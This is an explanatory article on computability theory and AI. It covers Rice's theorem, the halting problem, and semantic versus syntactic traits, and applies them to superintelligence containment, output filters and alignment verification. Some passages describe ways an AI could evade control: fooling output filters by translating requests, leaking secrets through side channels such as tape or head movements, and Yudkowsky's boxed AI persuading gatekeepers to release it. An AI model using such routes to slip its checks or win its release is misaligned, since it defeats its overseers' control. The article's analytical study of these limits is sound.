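# Semantic and syntactic properties of AI systems: when checking what a system computes is not enough

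## What a system computes and how it computes it

A semantic property of a computer program depends only on which output the program gives for each input. A syntactic property also depends on how the program arrives at that output, so two programs with identical outputs can have different syntactic properties. The distinction comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what machines can and cannot calculate. It applies to AI systems because they are programs. For example, whether a chatbot will ever print the recipe for a nerve agent is a semantic question, while whether it reached its answer by the reasoning it displays is a syntactic one.

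Two short programs show the difference. Both take a whole number n and return the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. One uses a loop that starts a running total at zero and adds 1, then 2, then 3, until it has added n. The other computes n(n+1)/2. For n = 1,000 both return 500,500, but the loop performs a thousand additions, while the formula takes one addition, one multiplication and one division. For n = 1 trillion, the formula still takes three operations, but the loop runs for more than a quarter of an hour at a billion additions a second.

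Software routinely replaces one method with another that computes the same result. *When compilers surprise you* (Godbolt, 2025) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) turning a summing loop into a closed formula. The loop adds the integers from 1 to v − 1, where v is its input, so the formula is v(v−1)/2. The processor never runs the loop the programmer wrote, which suggests that even source code can be a poor guide to how a program works.

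### Functions, programs and traits

In mathematics, a function pairs inputs with outputs, for example 1 with 1, 2 with 3, and 3 with 6. It does not specify how to get from the input to the output. Since a program may run forever on some inputs, computability theory allows partial functions, which are undefined on those inputs. Two partial functions are equal when they are undefined on the same inputs and give the same output on all the others.

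A program is a finite list of instructions that computes such a function. The loop and the formula are different programs that compute the same function. A program's behaviour class is the set of all programs that compute the same function as it does.

A trait is the set of programs that have some property. Fox (2024) introduced the term in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* to ask what anyone could prove about AI systems in general. A trait is semantic if the programs in each behaviour class either all have it or all lack it. A trait is syntactic if, in at least one behaviour class, some programs have it and others lack it. Many authors write "extensional" for semantic and "intensional" for syntactic. For example, Bucciarelli (2011) explains in *Extensional Collapse Situations I* that whether a machine is undefined on input 0 is extensional, but whether its computation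 on input 0 takes more or less than 100 steps is intensional.

### Turing machines and the padding lemma

Proofs about all programs need an exact definition of a program, and the usual choice is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has a tape of squares, each holding one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, a table of rules uses the current state and the scanned symbol to determine which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. If the machine reaches a halting state, it stops, and what remains on the tape is its output.

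The encyclopedia's adding machine needs four working states. It represents a number n by n+1 strokes, so the sum 3 + 4 starts as four strokes, a gap and five strokes. The machine erases the leftmost stroke, fills the gap with a stroke, returns to the left end and erases one more. The eight remaining strokes represent 7.

Turing machines are impractical for writing serious software, but given enough time and tape, they can compute anything an ordinary programming language can. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, which extends this claim to every mechanical procedure. This equivalence concerns what a device can compute, not how it does so. Results about Turing machines therefore carry over to other kinds of program, and *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same vocabulary to networks that feed their internal state back into themselves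 at every step.

Later proofs rely on the fact that one machine can take another's rules as input, which is possible because the rules are a finite text. Turing used this fact to construct a universal machine, which reads the rules of any other machine from its tape and carries them out.

If we add a fifth state to the adding machine, and no rule ever leads to that state, we get a different machine with the same output on every input. We can keep adding idle states without limit, and each one gives another such machine. The padding lemma generalizes this: infinitely many programs compute any given computable function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* pads with arithmetic instead, adding a number m to the result and then subtracting it, which gives a different program for each m. Every behaviour class is therefore infinite, so if one machine has a semantic trait,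 infinitely many do. It follows that a trait shared by at least one machine but only finitely many must be syntactic.

With these definitions, six properties sort as follows.

| Property | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Always halts | Semantic | Programs for the same function are undefined on the same inputs |
| Never outputs a given word | Semantic | The function fixes every output |
| Returns 500,500 for n = 1,000 | Semantic | Every program for the sum does this |
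| Has 50 states | Syntactic | An idle state changes the count and leaves the output alone |
| Runs in under a second for n = 1 trillion | Syntactic | The formula does, the loop does not |
| Keeps a running total | Syntactic | The loop does, the formula does not |

The wording of the second row matters because "never writes the word on its tape" is a syntactic trait. Two machines can have the same outputs even if one writes the word as scratch work and erases it before halting, and the other never writes it.

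Philosophers of mind use "syntax" for the shapes of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and "semantics" for what the symbols mean. John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980 depends on that usage. Someone who follows a rulebook could give fluent replies in Chinese without understanding a word, and Searle concluded that syntax is not enough for semantics. A computability theorist would apply the labels almost the other way round. Conversing fluently in Chinese is a semantic property in that sense, because it depends only on the replies, while understanding is a syntactic property if it depends on how the replies are produced.

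### The halting problem

A trait is decidable if a single procedure can check any machine for it and always halt with the correct yes or no. Having 50 states is decidable because a procedure can count the states. Whether a program halts on a given input is undecidable. Each program either halts on a given input or doesn't, but no single procedure can correctly determine which for every program and input.

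Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual argument. Suppose a checker could take any program and any input, always halt, and correctly report whether the program halts on that input. We could then use it to build a program, q, that takes a program p and runs the checker on p with p's own text as the input. If the checker answers "halts", q loops forever. If it answers "does not halt", q stops. Now suppose we run q on its own text. If q halts, the checker must have answered "does not halt", and if q runs forever, the checker must have answered "halts". The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker exists.

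The argument still allows us to prove whether many particular programs halt. The summing loop, for example, halts because it counts up to n and stops. Running a program that halts will also eventually show that it does, but a program still running after a week might halt later or run forever.

Textbooks commonly credit Turing's 1936 paper with proving that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the problem nor the self-referential proof there, and Turing designed his machines to run forever. Turing did prove that the printing problem, the problem of determining whether a program will ever print a given symbol, is undecidable. A solution to the printing problem would yield a solution to the halting problem, and vice versa. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in his 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu still think it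 reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since his paper contains the ideas from which the result follows.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the undecidability to every semantic trait that some machines have and others lack.

### What counts as output

In the table above, "output" means what the program finally returns. This is the usual convention. *Lecture notes on the lambda calculus* (2008), for instance, identifies a program's observable behaviour with results such as the characters it prints. Under a different convention, some properties would move from one column to the other.

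Bucciarelli uses two small programs to argue that the boundary between semantic and syntactic properties depends on what a program is taken to mean. Each program takes a truth value x. The first returns "true" without reading x, while the second checks x and returns "true" either way. If x always arrives, they compute the same function, and waiting for the input is only a syntactic difference between them. If x comes from another computation that may never finish, the difference is semantic, because the programs no longer compute the same function: when x never arrives, the first still returns "true" and the second hangs.

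Running time can also count as part of what a program computes, depending on how programs are compared. *Interaction Improvement* (Lancelot, Manzonetto and colleagues, 2026) observes that the standard comparisons ignore the number of steps, and describes a finer one due to David Sands. In his comparison, one program improves on another if, in every setting where the other finishes, it finishes in no more steps. If each addition to the running total and each operation in the formula counts as one step, neither the loop nor the formula improves on the other. The formula always takes three steps, while the loop takes one step when n = 1 and more than three when n is greater than 3. Lancelot and colleagues count only the steps in which a program interacts with its surroundings, not its internal steps, which puts the boundary between what is computed and how in yet another place.

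This matters in cryptography because an attacker may be able to time a program. If it takes longer for some secret keys than for others, its running time leaks information about the key. *Breaking Bad* (2024) discusses the standard defence, which is to write code with no branch and no memory access that depends on a secret. For example, a routine might return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. The obvious version branches on the bit, while a safer version does the same arithmetic in both cases. Both compute the same function, so a compiler that preserves only the function may turn the safer version back into one that leaks, just as Godbolt's compiler was free to remove the loop. *FreeSBee* (2026) describes a compiler modified to respect timing as well. It traces where secret data flows and removes the differences in running time along those paths. Taking the same time for every key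 is a syntactic property to someone who sees only the encrypted message, but a semantic one to an attacker who can measure the running time.

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so whether a trait is semantic or syntactic can depend on what counts as output. If only the final answer counts, "considers the user's age in its written reasoning" is a syntactic trait, because another model could give the same answers with different reasoning or none. If the whole text counts, the trait is semantic. Whether the written reasoning correctly describes the computation that produced the answer is a syntactic question in both cases, because two networks could produce the same reasoning and answer through different computations.

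Turing's paper offers an old parallel. It describes, for any machine T, a second machine that prints T's complete configuration at every step, including the tape, the head position and the state. T's internal workings are then the second machine's output. But the second machine has internal workings of its own, and by the padding lemma infinitely many other machines print exactly the same record. A wider definition of output therefore covers more properties, but still leaves internal workings that the output does not determine.

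Counting time as part of the output also means that Rice's theorem no longer covers every nontrivial semantic property, because the theorem concerns only the function from inputs to final outputs. For example, "halts on input 0 within 100 steps" becomes a semantic property, but it can be decided by running the machine for 100 steps.

### Two reasons for looking inside

An examiner with black-box access to a system can only choose its inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the examiner read the code, or a neural network's weights (the numbers set by training), and record or change the system's internal states while it runs. An examiner might want white-box access for two quite different reasons.

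One reason black-box testing can fail is that the property may be defined by the system's internals. Suppose an examiner with black-box access wants to know whether a program for the sum keeps a running total. The loop keeps one and the formula does not, but both give the same answer to every input, so the examiner cannot tell them apart with any number of tests. More computing power or better-chosen inputs would not help.

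The other reason applies to properties of behaviour that would take too much testing to establish. Real computers store numbers in a fixed number of binary digits. With 32 digits and no negative numbers, the largest number is 4,294,967,295, and anything above it wraps round to zero and counts up again. The formula multiplies before it divides, so for n = 65,536 the product n(n+1) is slightly too large to fit, and the program returns 32,768. The loop returns the correct sum, 2,147,516,416. The two programs therefore compute different functions on this hardware, although a tester who tried every n from 1 to 65,535 would have seen them agree every time. A programmer can quickly find the problem by reading the formula.

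Here the property, "returns the correct sum for n = 65,536", is semantic, and the code is only evidence about it. A single test at the right input would also expose the error, and a tester could try all 4.3 billion possible values of n. Trying every input quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow. A program that takes two such numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take over 580 years.

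## Why no procedure decides a behavioural property of every program

Reading the formula can expose an error that 65,535 tests missed, but Henry Gordon Rice's theorem shows that no tool can correctly decide, for every program, whether its code has a given nontrivial semantic property. Such a property concerns a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it. White-box access does not remove this limit, because the theorem already assumes that the tool can read the whole program.

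### The proof for a forbidden string

Take the property "never outputs the forbidden string", where the string might be the recipe for a nerve agent. Suppose we had a checker that could take any program, always halt, and correctly report whether the program has this property. We could then use it to find out whether any machine M halts on any input x. To do so, we write a new program, B, which ignores its own input and takes three steps:

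1. Run M on x.
2. If M halts, discard the result.
3. Output the forbidden string.

If M halts on x, B reaches the third step and outputs the forbidden string. If M runs forever on x, B never gets past the first step and outputs nothing. B therefore has the property exactly when M does not halt on x, so we could use the checker to decide whether M halts on x. Since no procedure can solve the halting problem, the checker cannot exist.

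The whole method would always finish, because writing B only means pasting M and x into a template, the checker halts by assumption, and nobody has to run B.

Such a checker could settle hard mathematical questions. Let M search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and halt if it finds them. Pierre de Fermat asserted in about 1637 that no such numbers exist, and nobody proved it until Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s. A checker meant only to detect one string would have settled the question from a few lines of code.

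### From one property to all of them

The same construction works for any nontrivial semantic trait T. Suppose a program that loops forever on every input lacks T. Because T is nontrivial, some program b has it. To find out whether M halts on x, we write a program P that runs M on x, discards the result, then runs b on P's input and returns b's output. P computes the same function as b if M halts on x, and the same function as the endless loop otherwise, so P has T exactly when M halts on x. A decider for T would again solve the halting problem. If the endless loop has T, as in the case of the forbidden string, we choose a b that lacks T, and P then lacks T exactly when M halts on x.

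The proof relies on T being semantic to conclude that the new program has T because b does. For a syntactic trait, that conclusion can be false. For example, if b has 50 states, the new program has more, because it contains M's rules as well as b's. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't determine which syntactic traits are decidable, though later theorems show that some traits involving running time are undecidable.

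### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem is about a procedure that handles every program, always halts and is always right. Useful tools give up at least one of these.

The property is often easy to prove for a single program. The summing loop, for example, outputs only digits, so it never outputs a recipe. Even for a program that nobody understands, either the procedure that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is correct, although we may not know which. Only an infinite collection of questions can be undecidable, so the question about a single program never is.

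A procedure can also answer correctly for a restricted class of programs. Many programming languages have a type checker, which rejects any program that might, for example, multiply a number by a word. It also rejects some harmless programs, such as one where the faulty multiplication is in a branch that never runs. Passing the type checker is a decidable syntactic property, and every program that passes has the semantic property of never making that kind of error.

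A procedure can detect every unsafe program if we let it run forever on the safe ones. It runs the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. This search eventually finds the forbidden string if the program outputs it on any input, and otherwise never ends. This is called semi-decision. No procedure can eventually confirm every safe program, because we could run it alongside the search and one of the two would always finish, which would decide the property for every program.

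A checker can halt on every program and never be wrong if it is allowed to answer "unknown". Engineers can keep improving such a checker, but it will always answer "unknown" on some programs.

### The argument applied to superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting argument to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper models the AI as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world through its output. Containing R means stopping it whenever running it on D would harm humans, and letting it run otherwise. This requires a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always halts and correctly determines whether harm would follow.

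They assume that someone could specify harm precisely, though they do not define it themselves. They also assume that R's programming language includes an operation, HarmHumans(), that harms humans and takes a finite time. This operation takes the place of the forbidden string. A program called HaltHarm runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then executes HarmHumans(). Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so a procedure that decides Harm would solve the halting problem. The proof does not need a specific definition of harm, because it works for any definition under which at least one finite action is harmful.

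The argument so far shows only that no procedure can judge every program, whereas a superintelligence would be one particular program. To extend the result to that program, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any Turing machine and that D can include any input to such a machine. They conclude that containment is incomputable, and that a practical checker would, in the best case, have a small but positive error rate. In *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, co-author Iyad Rahwan says a containment algorithm is unusable if nobody can tell whether it is still analysing a threat or has stopped to contain it. Anyone waiting for a search to find a forbidden output would have a similar problem.

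A single program can raise an undecidable question. An interpreter, like Turing's universal machine, runs whatever code it receives. Engineers may understand every line of the interpreter, but no procedure can decide, for every input, whether it will output the forbidden string, because the input might be B. Alfonseca and colleagues, however, assume only that R can run any code, not that it will. A system could have that ability and still refuse to run most programs, or refuse to do anything harmful after running them.

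They also conclude that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is a nontrivial property. Their statement of Rice's theorem leaves out the word "semantic". Without it the theorem is false, because having 50 states is a nontrivial property of a Turing machine and is decidable. Fox rejects their conclusion about superintelligence because he suspects that intelligence and containment are both syntactic properties.

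To show how hard containment would be in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues compare it to the busy beaver problem of finding the halting machine with n states that leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape. When they wrote, the five-state record was 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 machines remained that nobody had proved to run forever. No procedure solves the problem for every n, but in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining five-state machines and proved that the record cannot be beaten.

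### Choosing which program to build

A month after the paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which argues that engineers study particular programs and have no need to judge arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, researchers have formally verified that an operating system was correctly implemented. The response also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. An AI system could outperform people at every task they routinely face without running such programs, so engineers could build one that doesn't. CSER accepts that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice, and considers this a great potential source of risk.

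Alfonseca and colleagues had already dismissed restricted classes of programs as useless for containing a superintelligence, partly because developers would write the superintelligence in a language that can express any computation. That reason is weak, because some programs written in such languages, including the summing loop, provably halt.

A better reason for doubt is that engineers choose a neural network's architecture and training data but leave its weights to training, whereas they write an ordinary program directly. Rice's theorem does not stop anyone from proving something about the resulting network, but nobody designed it with a proof in mind.

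Another doubt concerns programs that change themselves. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains that undecidability is a problem if a program could rewrite itself into any other program, because a proof about it would then have to cover all of them. Real systems would base each new version on the existing program and their experience of the world, which may leave far fewer possibilities. Russell said that researchers knew little yet about how far experience could change the next version. He thought it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games, could never change its goal of maximizing the score. The proof would be harder for a system that could physically tamper with the device that reports the score.

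### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) base a design rule on the arbitrary-program objection. They propose using components with proven properties to build AI systems that always halt, instead of trying to align an arbitrary system afterwards. They assume a judge, a program that takes an input and the system's output and determines whether the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input.

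Their simplest example is a feed-forward network, which always halts because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If the input has L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and show each output to the judge. Alignment is therefore decidable in principle, but usually not in practice. For a prompt of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, the number of possible inputs has more than 2,400 digits.

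Ensuring that a program halts does not in general make its other nontrivial properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues write that it does. Consider a program C that takes a number n and runs M on x for at most n steps. If M halts within that time, C outputs the forbidden string, and otherwise 0. C always halts, and it outputs the forbidden string for some n if and only if M halts on x. A checker that could decide whether any always-halting program ever outputs the forbidden string would therefore solve the halting problem. This argument does not apply to the feed-forward network, because its inputs have a fixed length and there are only finitely many of them.

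A more practical proposal is to filter the output. The judge examines each output before release, and the system replaces anything the judge rejects with an acceptable default. This guarantees alignment for any system that halts, without a search through its inputs. For the forbidden string, the guarantee also covers systems that never halt, because they output nothing. We could put such a filter on the interpreter and prove that the filtered interpreter never outputs the forbidden string, whatever code it receives.

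Melo and colleagues recognize that the main practical difficulty is then defining the judge. A filter that blocks the exact text of a recipe, for example, would let through the same recipe in French. They note that people already fool language models by translating requests and answers into other forms.

Loops can also undo the guarantee. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and might never produce the token that ends its answer, so deployed systems cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop may run forever even if every call halts. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state when it reaches a limit, on the order of 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2^80 steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

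Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a finite, halting system is checkable only while it stays the same. In his model, a computable rule turns each program into its successor, and no procedure can decide, for every safe program, whether its successor will also be safe. He concludes that we can certify that a system will stay safe only if its behaviour has stopped changing. But a system that can rewrite everything except its output filter can keep changing its behaviour and still never output the forbidden string. Gumbau Mezquita would say that protecting the filter makes the system less general, so the disagreement is partly about how freely a system must be able to rewrite itself to count as general.

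### What a trusted checker cannot answer

Any checker that is never wrong must answer "unknown" for some programs. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, construct a program that such a checker cannot settle but that people who trust the checker can. They use three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know".
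- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level in these senses. In the simplest version of the proof, A is a deterministic checker that always halts and is meant to determine whether a program halts on every input. We write a program G that runs A on G's own text, then loops forever if A outputs that G always halts and returns 0 if A gives any other output.

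Suppose A is accurate. It cannot answer that G always halts, because G would then loop forever and the answer would be wrong. So A gives some other answer, and G returns 0 and halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore conclude that G always halts, but A can never give that answer. The full proof also covers checkers that use randomness or sometimes run forever. In that proof, G receives a record of A's computation as part of its input and checks that the record is valid.

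Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other nontrivial semantic properties, under some conditions on A's behaviour. They also prove a version for a decidable question, whether a program halts within T steps. For any T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but an accurate A needs almost T steps to reach the same answer. A similar problem remains if A can give probabilities that only have to be within 0.25 of the true ones. If A always halts, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which A always abstains.

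A system fails the definition of human-level reasoning if it misses a single problem that a human can solve. A checker could correctly verify every program ever used and still fail the definition because it cannot settle G. Engineers could build a new checker that settles G, but the same construction would give another program that the new checker cannot settle.

The theorem also does not show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that it does. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could give the same proof about G. The proof also depends on that assumption. If A wrongly answers that G always halts, G will loop forever, and everyone who trusted A will have reached a false conclusion.

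## Dividing a trait into a semantic part and a syntactic part

Rice's theorem covers traits that depend only on behaviour, but many traits people want in an AI system also depend on method. A self-driving bus, for example, has to choose a safe path and choose it in time. Fox sorts the machines that have such a trait into two groups, depending on whether every machine with the same behaviour also has the trait. He uses this division to ask whether a procedure could recognize intelligent, contained or moral machines.

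### Sorting the machines in a trait

Suppose a machine M has a trait T. If every machine that computes the same function as M also has T, then M belongs to the semantic part of T. If some machine that computes the same function lacks T, then M belongs to the syntactic part. The syntactic part is therefore empty for a semantic trait and contains at least one machine for a syntactic trait.

The semantic and syntactic parts of a trait are sets of machines, not clauses in its wording. For example, the trait "halts on every input and has an even number of states" has an empty semantic part, although its wording combines a semantic condition with a syntactic one. Adding an idle state to any machine with this trait makes the number of states odd without changing the function it computes, so no behaviour class lies entirely inside the trait.

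If we replace "and" with "or", the trait becomes "halts on every input, or has an even number of states". Its semantic part consists of all the machines that always halt, because they have the trait regardless of their number of states. Its syntactic part consists of the machines that have an even number of states but run forever on some input. Any of these would lose the trait if we added an idle state.

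Others had used similar ideas. *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) follows Moyen and Simonsen in calling a set of programs "partially extensional" if it contains at least one whole behaviour class, which in Fox's terms means that the set's semantic part is not empty.

Fox restates Rice's theorem as a result about traits. The Open Logic Project, a free collection of logic teaching materials, numbers all programs and uses the standard term "index set" for the set of numbers belonging to the programs in a semantic trait. In these terms, the theorem is that no nontrivial index set is decidable.

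Joining semantic traits with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another semantic trait. If everything we want from a machine concerns only its behaviour, then whether a machine meets the whole list of requirements is undecidable, unless every machine meets it or none does. Fox concludes that a procedure could recognize the machines we want only if the list also includes something about how they work.

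### Syntactic traits that no procedure can decide

Adding a syntactic part to a trait may not make it decidable, because some syntactic traits are undecidable too. Fox argues for this using the traits "has n states and halts on every input", one for each number n. He supposes that all of them are decidable, and infers that a single procedure could take any machine, any input and any n, and determine whether the machine has n states and halts on that input. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem.

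One gap in this argument is that having a correct procedure for each n does not give us a single procedure that works for every n, because we may have no way of finding the right one for a given n. With a fixed tape alphabet, there are only finitely many machines with n states (about 63 trillion with two symbols, five working states and one halting state). Some finite list therefore contains exactly the machines that always halt, and a procedure that looks machines up in that list decides the trait, even if nobody knows which list is correct. Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that a machine with two states can imitate any other machine if it has enough symbols. The traits may therefore well be undecidable if the alphabet can grow without limit, but proving that would take a different argument.

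The second gap is between halting on every input and halting on one. A machine that halts on the input we care about but runs forever on another lacks the trait. A decider for the trait would output "no" for this machine, and we could not tell from that whether it halts on the input we care about.

The trait "halts on every input and has an even number of states" avoids both problems. Suppose we had a decider for this trait. Given any machine, we could add an idle state if it has an odd number of states, then run the decider on the result. The decider would return "yes" exactly when the original machine always halts. Rice's theorem rules this out, because "always halts" is a nontrivial semantic trait. Fox was therefore right that a syntactic trait can be undecidable.

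### Finitely many exceptions

Suppose a trait belongs only to the machines that always halt and to one other machine, L, which loops forever. The semantic part contains the machines that always halt, and the syntactic part contains only L. We could turn a decider for this trait into a decider for "always halts" by adding an instruction to answer "no" for L. Since "always halts" is undecidable, this trait is too.

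Fox proves a general version, his Theorem 8. A trait is undecidable if its semantic part is not empty and its syntactic part contains at least one machine but only finitely many. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a procedure decides the trait T.
2. Write down the finite list of machines in the syntactic part.
3. Build a new procedure that answers "no" for any machine on the list and otherwise gives the same answer as the decider for T.
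4. The new procedure decides the semantic part of T.
5. The semantic part is itself a semantic trait. Some machines have it, and the machines on the list do not, so it is nontrivial.
6. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide it, so T is undecidable.

The theorem combines Rice's theorem with the fact that finitely many exceptions never change whether a set is decidable. The proof uses the list only to recognize the exceptions, so it also works for an infinite syntactic part if a procedure can decide which machines belong to it.

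As Fox states it, the theorem applies to few traits that anyone would care about. Suppose that adding an idle state, one the machine never uses, doesn't affect whether a machine has the trait. If the syntactic part contains one machine, it must also contain that machine with one idle state, with two, and so on, which makes it infinite. The theorem therefore applies only to traits that a machine can gain or lose when an idle state is added.

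The trait "halts on every input, or has an even number of states" is undecidable, although the theorem does not apply to it because its syntactic part is infinite. Given any machine, we can add an idle state if necessary to make the number of states odd. The resulting machine has the trait exactly when the original halts on every input.

"Does not halt on the empty input within 100 steps" also has an infinite syntactic part, but it is decidable, because we can run the machine for 100 steps and check whether it halts. Its semantic part includes every machine that returns 1,000 strokes on every input. A Turing machine writes at most one symbol per step, so no machine in this behaviour class can finish within 100 steps, and they all have the trait. The syntactic part includes any machine that runs for 200 steps before returning a single stroke, because a faster machine could return the same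 stroke at once and would lack the trait.

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide the semantic part of this trait, but the trait as a whole is decidable. A procedure can run the machine for 100 steps and answer "yes" if it is still running, without working out which part the machine belongs to, that is, whether the delay was unavoidable or the machine took unnecessary steps. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives a similar example of a decidable question that Rice's theorem does not cover: whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on input 1776.

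| Trait | Semantic part | Syntactic part | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always halts | The whole trait | Empty | No |
| Has an even number of states | Empty | The whole trait | Yes |
| Always halts and has an even number of states | Empty | The whole trait | No |
| Always halts, or has an even number of states | Machines that always halt | Machines with an even number of states that sometimes run forever | No |
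| Does not halt on the empty input within 100 steps | Machines for functions that no machine can compute that fast on the empty input | Slow machines for functions that another machine can compute that fast | Yes |

A nontrivial trait with a non-empty semantic part can be decidable only if its syntactic part is infinite. Even then, it may be undecidable, as the last two rows show. If the semantic part is empty, the trait can also be either decidable or undecidable.

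### Limits on time and memory

Fox next considers traits that limit the resources a machine uses. He borrows a general definition of a resource from the computer scientist Manuel Blum. The amount used must be defined for the inputs on which the machine halts, and only for those, and a procedure must be able to check whether a machine used a given amount on a given input. The number of steps and the number of tape squares used both meet these conditions.

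A trait is time-bounded if a single computable limit, which depends only on the length of the input, bounds the number of steps that every machine with the trait takes on every input. "Halts within 1,000 steps on inputs of up to ten symbols, and within a million steps on longer ones" is time-bounded. "Runs in polynomial time" is not, because each machine can have its own polynomial. For any proposed limit, some polynomial-time machine exceeds it by taking useless steps before it starts work.

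Fox proves that every nontrivial time-bounded trait is syntactic. Adding useless steps to a machine slows it without changing its output, so each behaviour class contains machines that exceed the time limit. The same holds for memory and any other resource that a machine can always use more of while computing the same function.

The proof establishes the stronger result that the semantic part of a time-bounded trait is always empty. If the trait allows 1,000 steps on the empty input, for example, we can make any machine with the trait pass through 1,001 extra states before it begins. The machine then computes the same function but no longer has the trait, so no behaviour class lies entirely inside the trait.

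### Intelligence, morality and speed

Fox conjectures that intelligence is time-bounded. He imagines that the ChatGPT released in November 2022 had taken a year to reply to each query. He thinks the delay would have affected how intelligent we judged the system to be, however impressive its replies.

Fox's argument about morality uses the example of a self-driving bus that is carrying twenty schoolchildren and has less than a second to choose a path. It can continue straight off a 400-metre bluff, stop by hitting a cyclist at 30 km/h, or stop by hitting a car full of elderly people head-on at the equivalent of 65 km/h. If the system takes too long to decide, the bus goes over the edge. Fox accepts that one slow decision would not make a machine immoral. But a machine that was too slow in almost every such situation would almost always allow the worst outcome, and he would not call it moral.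 He therefore conjectures that morality is time-bounded as well.

He is more confident about superintelligence. By definition, a superintelligent machine far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, and some of these, such as bullet chess, must be done quickly. Finally, he conjectures that the trait combining everything we want from an intelligent machine is bounded in time, memory or a similar resource.

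These examples do not justify a limit on every input. The bus argument, for instance, rules out only machines that are nearly always slow. A strict limit also conflicts with Nick Bostrom's argument, which Fox cites, that intelligent machines must be universal. On some inputs, a universal machine simulates an endless loop and never halts, so it cannot have any time-bounded trait. If Bostrom's claim and Fox's first conjecture were both true, no machine could be intelligent. A real assistant that runs its users' code can stop after a fixed time, but it is then universal only up to that cut-off.

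We can conclude that intelligence is syntactic from a weaker assumption, that any intelligent machine would stop being intelligent if we slowed it down enough on every input. Each intelligent machine would then share its behaviour class with a machine too slow to count as intelligent, so the semantic part of intelligence would be empty. This assumption still allows an intelligent machine to be slow, or even to run forever, on some inputs.

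The ChatGPT example still has a problem, because people notice how many seconds a program takes, while a Turing machine's running time is counted only in steps. The same program could take the same number of steps on two computers but finish in a second on one and a year on the other. If we would call only the faster computer intelligent, then intelligence is a trait of a program running on particular hardware, not of the program alone. Fox's argument works if we specify the hardware first.

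### The erased secret

In his argument about containment, which does not depend on speed, Fox divides all information into classified and unclassified. Classified information is anything that would harm people if other agents could freely access it. A contained machine must not reveal classified information through its output or through the process by which it computes that output.

The second condition makes the trait syntactic. Take any machine M and build a machine N that does the following:

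1. Move to the right of the input on the tape.
2. Write a classified string, such as a launch code.
3. Erase it.
4. Run M on the original input.

N has the same output as M on every input, but anyone watching the tape can read the secret before N erases it. Fox adds that a machine could leak a secret without writing it, for example by encoding it in binary as left and right movements of the head.

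We can build N from any machine M, so every behaviour class includes a machine that is not contained. The semantic part of containment is therefore empty, as it is for time-bounded traits.

How much the second condition matters depends on who can observe the tape. A secret that N writes and erases reaches no one if nobody can observe it. But if an attacker can observe the tape, it is effectively a second output, like the running time of cryptographic code, and containment may be semantic relative to everything the attacker sees.

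Fox suspects that containment is undecidable even though it is syntactic. As evidence he cites five experiments from 2002 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text chat and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. Yudkowsky succeeded in three. This suggests that people are a weak point in any containment scheme, but it has little bearing on decidability, which is about whether a procedure could correctly classify every machine.

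### What is left of the case against containment

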